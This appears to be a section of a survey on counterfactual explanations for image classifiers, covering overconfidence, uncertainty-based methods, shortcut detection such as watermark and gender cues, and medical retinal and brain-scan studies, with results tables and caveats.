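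A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by 0.009, or about 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A budget of 3, spread evenly, changes each number by about 14 steps, but the program could instead use it to turn three black pixels white.

The class t can be the class the classifier already predicts. An ordinary counterfactual always aims at a different class, but here the program can also search for image changes that would raise the classifier's confidence in its current prediction.

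All nine CIFAR-10 models in the study misclassified the main example, a photograph of a dog. Augustin and colleagues ran the search in two directions, towards "dog" and towards the wrong class, with budgets from 0.5 to 3. With the plain model, such searches reach very high confidence almost immediately in both directions while adding only fine-grained noise to the picture. The model can therefore assign near-certainty to either class, although a person sees no relevant difference between the two versions.

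With the robust models, recognisable features of the target class appear as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, these were typically pointed ears for cats, antlers for deer and wheels for cars, often from a budget of about 1. When a photograph of a dog is misclassified, the image made for "dog" then shows which missing features would have led to the correct label, while the image made for the wrong class shows which patterns raise the classifier's confidence in its mistake.

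A classifier can pass this test and still be wrong. The robust models also misclassified the dog, so a classifier may weigh visible features incorrectly even when its confidence is tied to them. A plain classifier fails the test on practically every image, which is a good reason to distrust its confidence in general but doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

Some apparent errors are really errors in the labels, and searching towards the "true" class is pointless when the label is wrong. Augustin and colleagues found a clearly mislabelled frog among the 70 CIFAR-10 test pictures that every model got wrong. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the models shared 199 errors, and four of the first eight in a random selection had obviously wrong labels.

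### How RATIO ties confidence to visible features

RATIO stands for "robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution". It trains the classifier to minimise the sum of two terms:

robustness term: average over training images of the highest value of −log p_y(z) within distance ε_in

low-confidence term: λ × average over unrelated images of the highest value of −(1/K) × (log p₁(z) + … + log p_K(z)) within distance ε_out

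The robustness term applies ordinary adversarial training, with y as the correct label. For each training image, an attack searches for the nearby picture z on which the classifier gives y the lowest probability, and training then raises that probability. Augustin and colleagues used an ε_in of 0.25 or 0.5 and named the resulting models RATIO-0.25 and RATIO-0.5.

The low-confidence term uses pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. K is the number of classes, and the loss is lowest when all of them have equal probability. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, and the loss rises to 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each. The attack looks for the picture with the highest loss within a distance of 1 of each unrelated image, so the classifier has to keep its confidence low on nearby pictures too. The weight λ reflects how common unfamiliar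 images will be, compared with familiar ones, when the classifier is used.

Removing parts of RATIO gives several other methods. Removing the low-confidence term leaves adversarial training, and removing the attack on training images leaves ACET, which Hein and colleagues used for their second network. Removing both attacks leaves outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on the unrelated images but not on their neighbours. Comparing these methods on CIFAR-10 can therefore show what each part contributes.

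| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUC | Worst-case AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 1.0% | 62.0% | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 2.9% | 31.9% | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 2.8% | 39.1% | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial, ε_in = 0.5 | 90.8% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial, ε_in = 0.25 | 94.0% | 2.2% | 55.2% | 92.7 | 42.0 |
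| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5% | 2.7% | 33.9% | 95.0 | 84.3 |

The AUC is the AUROC from the first section on a scale of 0 to 100. It measures how likely the classifier is to be more confident on a CIFAR-10 test image than on an unfamiliar image, such as a house number or random noise. The worst-case AUC measures the same thing after an attack has raised the confidence on each unfamiliar image as far as it can within a distance of 1 from the original.

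The plain model has the lowest calibration error in the table but also the highest mean confidence on unfamiliar images, 62.0% against an ideal of 10%. Its worst-case AUC of 1.6 means that an altered unfamiliar image almost always gets higher confidence than a genuine test image. RATIO-0.25 cuts the mean confidence to 33.9% and raises the worst-case AUC to 84.3, but lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls further, from 81.5% to 74.4%, and the worst-case AUC reaches only 54.5.

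All the calibration errors in the table were measured after temperature scaling, which RATIO needs because it starts out underconfident on familiar images. It is trained to give low confidence on half its training images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, RATIO-0.25 had a calibration error of 20.0% before scaling, against 1.1% for an adversarially trained model. But a classifier's calibration depends on which images its users expect to give it. When Augustin and colleagues made half the images unfamiliar and gave those random labels, RATIO's error fell to 6.6% and the other model's rose to 24.2%.

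### Good counterfactuals from an overconfident model

Ordinary adversarial training improves counterfactuals but does little to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, training with an ε_in of 0.5 gave counterfactuals about as good as RATIO's. But the model's mean confidence on unfamiliar images was 55.8%, not far below the plain model's, and its AUC was 88.9, worse than the plain model's 94.2. This isn't surprising, because adversarial training doesn't involve unfamiliar images.

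The fixed-budget search exposes overconfidence if it starts from an unfamiliar picture and targets the class the model already predicts. With adversarial training, confidence was high well before any feature of that class appeared. With RATIO, confidence usually started low and rose as the features emerged. Anyone who tests a robust classifier only on familiar pictures could easily miss this overconfidence.

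*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a similar weakness on ImageNet. It compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, using 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar images. Among the versions less accurate than the standard one, most of which had adversarial training, lower accuracy tended to go with poorer detection, and the decline was especially steep for softmax confidence. Training recipes that raised accuracy above the standard version's also made detection slightly worse on average.

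RATIO also has failures. Some counterfactuals between "car" and "truck" moved the confidence from 0 to 1 but were not very informative to a person. In other cases, confidence reached 1.0 with no interpretable features. On CIFAR-100, most failures involved the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Augustin and colleagues suspect this is because many of the unrelated training images contain people, so RATIO lowered the model's confidence on features that these classes need. On larger photographs, the new features often looked like a transparent layer over the original, and every model sometimes gave these faint shapes extremely high confidence.

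RATIO trains a new classifier, so its counterfactuals cannot show whether a hospital's existing classifier, trained without RATIO, was overconfident when it assigned 0.98 confidence to its prediction for a scan.

### Finding out why a model is uncertain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, start at the other end of the confidence scale. Their method takes an input on which the model is uncertain and finds a small, realistic change that would make it certain. CLUE, short for "counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations", searches the latent vectors of a VAE, one of the image generators described in the previous section, and minimises

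H(G(z)) + λ × (sum of absolute differences between G(z) and x)

G(z) is again the generated image, and H is the entropy of the model's class probabilities, the sum of −p × log p over the classes. H is 0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two classes, and 0.06 when one of them has 0.99. There is no target class, because a confident prediction of any class counts.

Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE mainly to Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions from many plausible settings of the network's weights. This averaging tends to make them less certain about inputs unlike the training data. For one malformed digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a step along the pixel gradient produced a noisy picture that the network classified with certainty. CLUE instead redrew the lower part of the digit.

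To check that such changes remove real ambiguity, Antorán and colleagues trained a second generator on MNIST and treated it as the ground truth. They trained a new network on its artificial digits and made counterfactuals for the digits on which this network was uncertain. They then used the second generator to compute how ambiguous the counterfactuals were, so that a change that only fooled the network would not count. They combined the reduction in ambiguity with the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). CLUE scored 0.27, and the gradient step scored 0.68. In a user study with tabular data, CLUE also helped people predict when a model would be uncertain.

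But the generator can distort the explanation. A weak VAE can reduce the classifier's uncertainty about a digit just by copying it, because the copy leaves out strokes that the VAE cannot reproduce. CLUE then marks those strokes as if they had caused the uncertainty. More capable generators reduced this problem.

One uncertain digit may have several explanations. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, first ran CLUE from many starting points within a fixed distance in latent space, but found that many of the results were nearly the same. Their ∇-CLUE searches for k images together and minimises

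(average CLUE objective of the k images) − λ_D × (diversity of the k images)

One measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of latent vectors. In one case, the set of counterfactuals showed that an unclear digit could most easily become a confident 7 or a confident 9. This tells a user more than a single image would, because it shows which classes the model can't separate. Ley and colleagues also proposed GLAM-CLUE, which learns one shift in latent space for a whole group, such as from uncertain 4s to certain 4s. It can then explain each image in a single step, without a new search.

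None of these methods finds confident errors. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on roughly the 20% of test inputs with the highest uncertainty, and its successors also start from uncertain inputs. The meerkat image classified as "bear" with 0.98 confidence has an entropy of only 0.10, so it would probably never be selected for CLUE. Even if it were, CLUE would have almost no uncertainty to remove. A Bayesian network might have given the meerkat a lower confidence, but that improvement would come from the network, not the explanation.

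### Counterfactuals built on uncertainty estimates

Uncertainty estimates can also help to make ordinary counterfactuals, the kind that change the predicted class. This requires a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a scrawled digit really could be a 4 or a 9. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when the model has seen nothing like the input. With an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, one can estimate both:

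total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose two networks each give 0.5 to "4" and 0.5 to "9". The total uncertainty is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one network instead gives "4" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average and the total uncertainty stay the same. But each network's entropy is now 0.20, so the epistemic part is 0.49. The networks disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine which label is correct.

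Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* that a counterfactual with low epistemic uncertainty should look realistic, and one with low aleatoric uncertainty should look unambiguous. They also noticed that they didn't need a separate uncertainty term, because if the ensemble's average probability for the target class reaches 1, every network must give that class a probability of 1, and both kinds of uncertainty are zero. Their program raises the average probability by repeatedly changing the most influential pixel. It needs no generator, and adversarial training of the ensemble made its images more realistic.

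Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turn this idea into a general framework. They define a plausible counterfactual as one with epistemic uncertainty near zero. A well-supported one also has low average epistemic uncertainty at the points around it. A counterfactual that should survive retraining needs low total uncertainty in its neighbourhood, since new data could otherwise move the boundary past it. Their two implementations performed competitively with existing methods, but they tested only tabular data, so it is unclear how well the framework would work for photographs.

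The approach depends on uncertainty estimates that rise away from the training data. Sokol and colleagues warn that a linear model can be very certain where there are no data. A search that relies on such a model could return an absurd counterfactual and report low uncertainty, hiding the overconfidence it was supposed to reveal. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree, and networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistake.

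*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes a more cautious system, which rejects counterfactuals for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. The counterfactual for the most uncertain MNIST test image was meaningless, and the system would rightly have rejected it. But the system would still explain a confident wrong prediction if its epistemic uncertainty was low.

### Distance to the boundary as a confidence score

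For a plain classifier, the smallest change that alters the prediction is usually invisible noise, so the resulting picture is useless, but the size of the change may still be informative. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses that size, called the robust radius, as a confidence score. It measures the radius by the largest change to any single number in the input. The two-number model reaches its boundary from (1, 1) when both numbers fall by 1, so the radius is 1. The radius is appealing as a confidence score because, like the straight-line distance, it stays the same when the weights double.

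Computing the exact radius for a deep network is intractable, so Yan and Weng follow a single attack direction, doubling the step until the prediction changes and then narrowing down where the change occurs. A faster version divides the predicted class's lead over each rival by the rate at which that lead shrinks, and takes the smallest result. It processed 825 images a second, compared with 952 for softmax confidence and 18 for FAB, a standard way of estimating the radius.

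On a ResNet-18 with standard training, the median radius was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. Yan and Weng designed radius aware training (RAT) to widen this gap. For training images that the network classifies correctly, RAT trains on the nearby version with the highest loss, which pushes the boundary away. For images that it misclassifies, RAT trains on the nearby version with the lowest loss, so a mistake close to the correct side adds little to the loss. The table shows the AUROC of each score for separating correct from wrong predictions.

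| Images and network | Softmax, standard training | Softmax, RAT | Radius, RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The radius is clearly useful on CIFAR-10. Catching 95% of the WideResNet's errors requires rejecting 59% of its correct predictions when using softmax confidence with standard training, but 14% when using the radius with RAT. On CIFAR-100 the radius has no advantage over softmax confidence from the same network, and on ImageNet it is worse than softmax confidence even with standard training. RAT also adds little to adversarial training. With the radius as the score on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.959 for RAT and 0.955 for adversarial training, a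 difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Yan and Weng also tested the scores on only those predictions above a confidence threshold, where overconfident errors are found. Every score got worse as they raised the threshold, which confirms that confident errors are hard to detect, but the radius worsened less than the other scores. This is the best evidence that distance adds useful information where softmax confidence fails, although the ImageNet result is a reason not to rely on it for large photographs.

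Testing a prediction with small random changes to the image is a poor substitute for using counterfactual images. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each picture, including a 2° rotation, slight blur and a little noise, and counted how often the label stayed the same. Among predictions with at least 0.90 confidence, this count separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.508, which is no better than chance. The gap between the top two scores had an AUROC of 0.773. These figures are rough because each run had only about 15 errors among 600 such predictions. The result is still plausible, since a mild change rarely moves an image directly toward the nearest boundary and can flip the label only if it shifts the scores enough to overcome the gap.

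There were exceptions when the confidence was already corrupted. In one, a score based on these mild changes separated clean pictures from ones an attacker had altered by up to 2/255 per pixel value, with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, so the altered pictures usually got higher confidence than the clean ones.

A short distance to the boundary suggests an error only when it is short compared with the same model's other predictions. In Yan and Weng's results for a ResNet-18, adversarial training increased the median distance to 0.00334 for correct predictions and 0.00049 for wrong ones, while a reversed form of the training reduced the medians to 0.00025 and 0.00005. A typical wrong prediction from the adversarially trained network was therefore further from the boundary than a typical correct one from the reverse-trained network. If nearly all of a model's predictions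 are close to the boundary, the model lacks robustness, but the short distances do little to identify which predictions are wrong.

The purpose of the score also matters. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) uses the radius to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, including those caused by attacks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) instead uses an estimate of the radius to flag predictions that a small attack could change, which may still be correct. A hospital worried about tampering would want these predictions flagged, but one that only wants to find wrong diagnoses could waste a doctor's time reviewing them.

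A long distance to the class boundary also does not show that a prediction is right, since the input can be far from all the training data too. Kalita and Singh found stable errors in small retinal scans, where one ResNet-50 kept its label after 93% of the mild changes but was right on only 62% of the scans. This was partly because healthy eyes made up 47% of the training scans but only a quarter of the test scans. Correcting for the different class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy, but many stable errors remained unexplained.

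## What do counterfactual images reveal about class boundaries and shortcuts?

To learn why a decision boundary is there, people have to look at what changes as an image crosses it, because the image's distance from the boundary doesn't explain this. One counterfactual shows only one way to cross, and the change may be peculiar to that image. With several dozen, an inspector can write down what changed in each and count how often each change occurs. The features that change repeatedly are the ones that separate the two classes for the model.

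The inspector then compares this list with the class definitions. A smile is defined by the shape of the mouth, so a counterfactual that turns "not smiling" into "smiling" should change the mouth. If the prediction flips while the mouth stays the same, the model is probably using a shortcut.

### The smile and the watermark

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately created a dataset with a shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) They added a watermark to the corner of 1,000 photographs from CelebA, making it bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the non-smiling faces. A network trained on 800 of the photographs classified 94% of the remaining 200 correctly. Its accuracy was only 51.3%, hardly better than chance, on test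 photographs where the watermark was unrelated to smiling.

Some counterfactuals for "smiling" gave the person a smile. In others, the mouth stayed closed, but a watermark became bolder and the prediction still changed. Delzer and Bender call these false counterfactuals because the model's prediction changes even though a person would still put the picture in the same class.

A shortcut of this kind can produce confident errors that no calibration test on pictures like the training set would catch. Suppose a classifier uses only the watermark and always reports a confidence of 0.98. It is right on 98% of pictures like those in its training set, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. On smiling faces with a faint watermark, it still reports 0.98 but is always wrong.

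Even when a counterfactual changes the mouth, the model may still be using the watermark as well. An inspector therefore needs several different counterfactuals for each picture.

### A smile classifier that uses gender

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, designed their DiVE method to supply them. They call a counterfactual trivial if it only adds or removes the attribute that the classifier should detect. DiVE searches the latent space of a VAE for several images at once and minimises

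(sum of classification losses) + λ × (sum of distances from the original) + α × (similarity between the changes)

The last term is large when two changes point in the same direction in latent space, so the search might alter the hair in one image and the glasses in another. A refined version estimates how strongly each latent number influences the classifier, groups the numbers that act together, and limits each search to one group. With a classifier of young faces, 51% of this version's explanations were non-trivial, compared with 44% for basic DiVE and 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN-based method.

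To test whether DiVE could expose a known bias, Rodríguez and colleagues trained two smile classifiers, one on a selection of CelebA in which the men smiled and the women did not, and the other on data without this link. A separate network, which recognised gender perfectly on these photographs, then classified the person's gender in every counterfactual. They measured bias as the share of counterfactuals in which gender changed along with the smile, and compared this share with an estimate of each classifier's actual bias.

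| Classifier and measure | Target "smiling" | Target "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Biased: gender changed in counterfactual | 22% | 36% |
| Biased: actual bias | 75% | 67% |
| Unbiased: gender changed in counterfactual | 10% | 7% |
| Unbiased: actual bias | 4% | 0% |

The counterfactuals revealed the bias but badly understated it. They also changed some people's gender when the classifier was unbiased, probably because the VAE does not store gender separately from other facial features. A share of 10% would therefore mean little without the biased classifier's 22% for comparison, so it is worth running the same test on a comparison model where one exists.

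### Retraining on counterexamples

A false counterfactual can also help to repair the model. An unsmiling face with a bold watermark is exactly the kind of picture that the training set lacked, and its correct label is known, because the mouth has not changed. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use such images in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD:

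1. Generate counterfactuals for the training images.
2. Ask a teacher, who knows what defines the classes, whether each image has really changed class.
3. If it has not, add it to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Validation accuracy is a poor measure of progress here because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead track the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 before retraining and 90 afterwards, the model now relies much more on the proper feature.

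The five datasets used to test CFKD each have one known shortcut. The table gives the average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on four groups of test images, split by class and by whether the shortcut feature is present. A model that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

| Dataset | Proper feature | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
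| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, smiling | Mouth | Boldness of the watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| CelebA, blond | Hair colour | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Signs of breast cancer | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (rat ovaries) | Layers of cells around the egg | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

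The counterfactuals also changed after the models were repaired. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the original Squares model changed its prediction when the background changed, while the repaired model changed its prediction when the square changed. For blond hair, the early counterfactuals added or removed make-up, and the later ones altered the hair. For follicles, the early counterfactuals altered the overall size, and the later ones altered the inner cells.

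In most of these experiments the teacher was a second network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut. This network is only a stand-in for a human expert, since anyone with enough such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on Squares, with a weaker shortcut. The person's judgements improved the classifier, though less than the network's did. Random judgements reduced the classifier to chance, which confirms that the gain came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

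CFKD's results depended heavily on the counterfactual method. It normally uses the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier and, after changing one feature, must change a different one in the next image. When Bender and colleagues substituted ACE, which filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, accuracy on the watermarked faces still reached 79.4%, but accuracy on Squares and Camelyon17 did not improve. One reason they give is that some older methods favour changes that cover few pixels. A watermark is small, while a background or a colour cast fills most of the picture. An inspector who relied on ACE could well have found the watermark and missed the other two shortcuts.

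### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repairs, all of which require information about which training images contain the shortcut feature. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC leaves the representation in place and penalises the network for responding to that direction.

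The conditions were deliberately hard. Apart from Follicles, each dataset had 1,000 images, and the rarest groups had only eight images for training and two for validation. When the four rival methods received perfect labels for the shortcut, CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests. Five of the tests used the same shortcuts as the table above. CFKD won four of those, though DFR came close on Follicles, with 82.7% against 83.9%. RR-ClArC won the fifth, on Camelyon17, by 81.3% to 78.7%. The other four tests used asymmetric datasets, in which the shortcut feature appears in half the images of one class and 2% of the other.

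| Asymmetric dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| CelebA, smiling | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| CelebA, blond | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where average accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the fault by looking at the counterfactuals, because judging whether an altered tissue sample is plausible takes a pathologist's training. Anyone reading counterfactuals in a field they do not know well would face the same difficulty.

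Perfect labels aren't available in practice, so Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcuts automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heat map for every image and clusters the maps to try to group images classified by a shortcut. It worked well only on Squares. Of the 30 photographs it identified as unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, six were. With SpRAy's labels in place of perfect ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the watermarked faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On the blond-hair data, SpRAy gave no usable labels and often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. Background colour may have been a real, unplanned shortcut, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

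CFKD's most attractive property is that it avoids this problem, because the teacher only has to recognise the proper feature and doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance. The size of its lead is less certain. Delzer and Bender both helped develop the 2025 version of CFKD, and their results for it on the five shared tests are identical to the earlier ones, so the comparison is not independent confirmation. The starting accuracy on Follicles is 65.9% in one paper and 72.5% in the other, so the improvement is either 18 or 11 points. DFR also had to reuse images that the network had already memorised, although its developers recommend fresh ones.

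### Signs of disease in the retina

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut beforehand. Researchers usually don't know a medical classifier's shortcuts in advance, so the useful check is whether its counterfactuals contain changes that doctors recognise as disease. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues did this check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used 92,745 photographs of the back of the eye (fundus photographs) from 27,926 people.

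They trained a plain classifier, a robust one and a diffusion model, then combined them by cone projection. The classifiers had to separate healthy or mildly affected eyes from those with moderate or worse disease. The plain one was right on 92.4% of the photographs and the robust one on 90.0%. Counterfactuals towards disease added spots that resembled small bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, while those towards health removed such spots. The main blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, stayed largely the same in both directions, so the picture still appeared to show the same person's eye.

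To test realism, Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers three images of the same class at a time, two real and one generated, for at most 20 seconds. Participants picked out the diffusion counterfactual 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 31.7% to 41.1%, so the result is consistent with guessing. When the generated images came from the older pixel search of Boreiko and colleagues, ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of them and AI researchers 80.6%, often helped by artificial lines and waves around the lesions.

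In a further test of whether the counterfactuals showed the intended class as well as looking real, five ophthalmologists graded 40 images as healthy or diseased. Half were real photographs, and half were counterfactuals made from images of the opposite class. The ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. For a counterfactual, the correct grade was the class that the classifier had guided the image towards. If the classifier had relied on something like a camera artefact, the counterfactuals might have contained altered artefacts and no lesions, leaving the doctors little basis for grading them.

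The result is encouraging but less firm than the two percentages suggest. Ilanchezian and colleagues used only generated images that more than five participants in the earlier realism test had taken for real. The test was also small. If the true figure for real images is 81%, the figure for generated ones could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%, given the reported uncertainty. One of the five ophthalmologists was an author of the paper, as were two of the AI researchers in the realism test.

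As with the photographs of apes, cone projection makes it unclear how much the plain classifier contributes to the counterfactual images. Without the robust classifier, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable.

### Moving further into a class

The retinal study also shows how the distance penalty affects the counterfactual image. With a strong penalty of 0.7, adding a few small and sometimes blurred lesions was enough to change the classifier's label from healthy to diseased. Lowering the penalty moved the image further into the diseased class, and the lesions became larger, sharper and more numerous. At 0.2, the program added big, bright lesions and redrew the blood vessels, which was more than the change of class required. A strong penalty is therefore better for locating the class boundary, while a weaker one shows more of what the classifier associates with the disease.

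Removing disease from an image was harder than adding it. At a penalty of 0.7, 27.0% of the attempts to remove disease failed to change the prediction, compared with 4.1% of the attempts to add it. At 0.5, the setting used in the tests with experts, the rates were 14.0% and 1.4%. A badly damaged retina needs changes almost everywhere before it looks healthy, while a few small spots can make a healthy eye look diseased.

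Ilanchezian and colleagues also trained a classifier with five grades of disease. Its counterfactuals give a rough idea of where it separates neighbouring grades. When one image was changed from moderate to mild, for instance, all its fatty deposits disappeared and a single small bulge appeared in a vessel. But the method failed for the two most severe grades, which made up about 1% of the main training set. Those counterfactuals had only a few scattered spots of bleeding, and the classifier gave the intended grade a probability below 0.25.

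Results were weaker for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists identified the generated scans more often than chance in every class, and two-thirds of the time when the scan was supposed to look normal. The program had replaced fluid-filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but left the retina's abnormal thickness unchanged.

This failure might point to a shortcut. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to tell sick from healthy scans by texture and to ignore thickness, because its training data consisted mostly of advanced cases. Or the diffusion model may have been unable to reshape the retina. Altering only the thickness and checking whether the prediction changes would help distinguish these explanations.

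### When the classes have no right answer

Doctors can describe what retinopathy looks like, but people disagree about which features define some other classes, so nobody can sort the counterfactuals for those classes into true and false. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) studies one such case, classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or fit to share.

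Their method, DeX, gives its explanations in words and never produces an altered picture. One AI model describes the photograph, and another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment". The program then works on the photograph's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Because text has embeddings in the same space, the program can subtract a tag:

new embedding = image embedding − direction of the tag

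It tries removing every combination of up to three tags and keeps those that change the classification from "private" to "public". For a picture of a driving licence, removing "license", "woman" and "issuing agency" together did this.

Baia and Cavallaro then grouped the removed tags by topic for classifiers trained on two different datasets. On PrivacyAlert, the tags that made a picture private mostly concerned nudity, sex and intimate moments. On VISPR, they also included people at events, cars with visible number plates, identity documents and smartphones. Baia and Cavallaro describe the narrow range of PrivacyAlert as a bias in the dataset, but a classifier that treats nudity as private is not using a shortcut as the watermark classifier was. The counterfactuals show which definition of privacy each model learned, and people still have to decide whether it is the one they want.

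One weakness of the method is that some predictions may flip by luck, since a photograph with ten tags offers 175 combinations to try. Baia and Cavallaro checked this by adding random noise to each embedding up to 200 times. The noise produced a confident flip (0.7 or higher) for 3% of the pictures in PrivacyAlert and 26% in VISPR. Some of the VISPR explanations may therefore name a tag that had little to do with the decision.

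### Edits that come only from the classifier

Most of the methods so far depend on an image generator, and the faults in DiVE's faces and the OCT scans show how the generator's limits can be confused with the classifier's. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no generator. It finds, for example, how little would have to change in a brain scan for the classifier to report a tumour.

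A program called ReX first takes scans that the classifier labels "tumour" and covers parts of them in many combinations. For each scan, it finds a minimal set of pixels that produces that label when everything else is hidden. To explain a scan labelled "no tumour", the method finds the most similar tumour scan and looks up the brightness values in its minimal set. It places a small rectangle on the new scan where the tumour pixels were and moves each pixel inside it towards the nearest of those values. If the label doesn't change, it takes larger steps and then tries a larger rectangle. If every rectangle fails, it returns nothing.

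Kelly and colleagues applied this method to 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. They report that it changed predictions while keeping the images closer to the originals than generator-based methods did. A doctor can also choose where to put the rectangle to test whether changing one particular structure is enough to change the prediction.

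The method copies brightness values but not their arrangement, so the altered patch need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage for auditing. If a meaningless grey patch makes the classifier report a tumour, the auditor has found a fault that a realistic image might have hidden. But adversarial examples also stay close to the original image, so a tiny change that flips the label may show only that the classifier is fragile.

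### What local examples leave out

Each counterfactual marks one point near a boundary, and a collection of such points can miss large parts of it. Squares is a rare case where researchers could draw the entire boundary, because two numbers determine each picture, apart from the square's position and some noise. Delzer and Bender generated pictures for a grid of these numbers and plotted the classifier's output. In the symmetric version, the boundary was almost a straight line that depended only on the background.

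In the asymmetric version, inspecting counterfactuals for only some kinds of images can hide a shortcut. Dark squares appear equally often on dark and bright backgrounds, but 98% of bright squares have a bright background. The model learned to answer "dark square" for nearly every picture with a dark background, though it mostly used the square when the background was bright. As a result, it misclassifies 88% of the bright squares on dark backgrounds. An inspector who makes counterfactuals only for dark squares on bright backgrounds would miss this problem, because each counterfactual flips the prediction by brightening the square, the feature the model should use.

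Nobody can plot a grid for photographs with 150,528 numbers, so inspectors must rely on samples. If a shortcut would appear in one counterfactual out of 20, a random sample of 60 has about a 5% chance of missing it. That assumes the method can show the shortcut at all, which ACE apparently could not do for the backgrounds in Squares. A set of counterfactuals can therefore be good evidence that a model uses a particular shortcut, but it can't establish that the model uses none.

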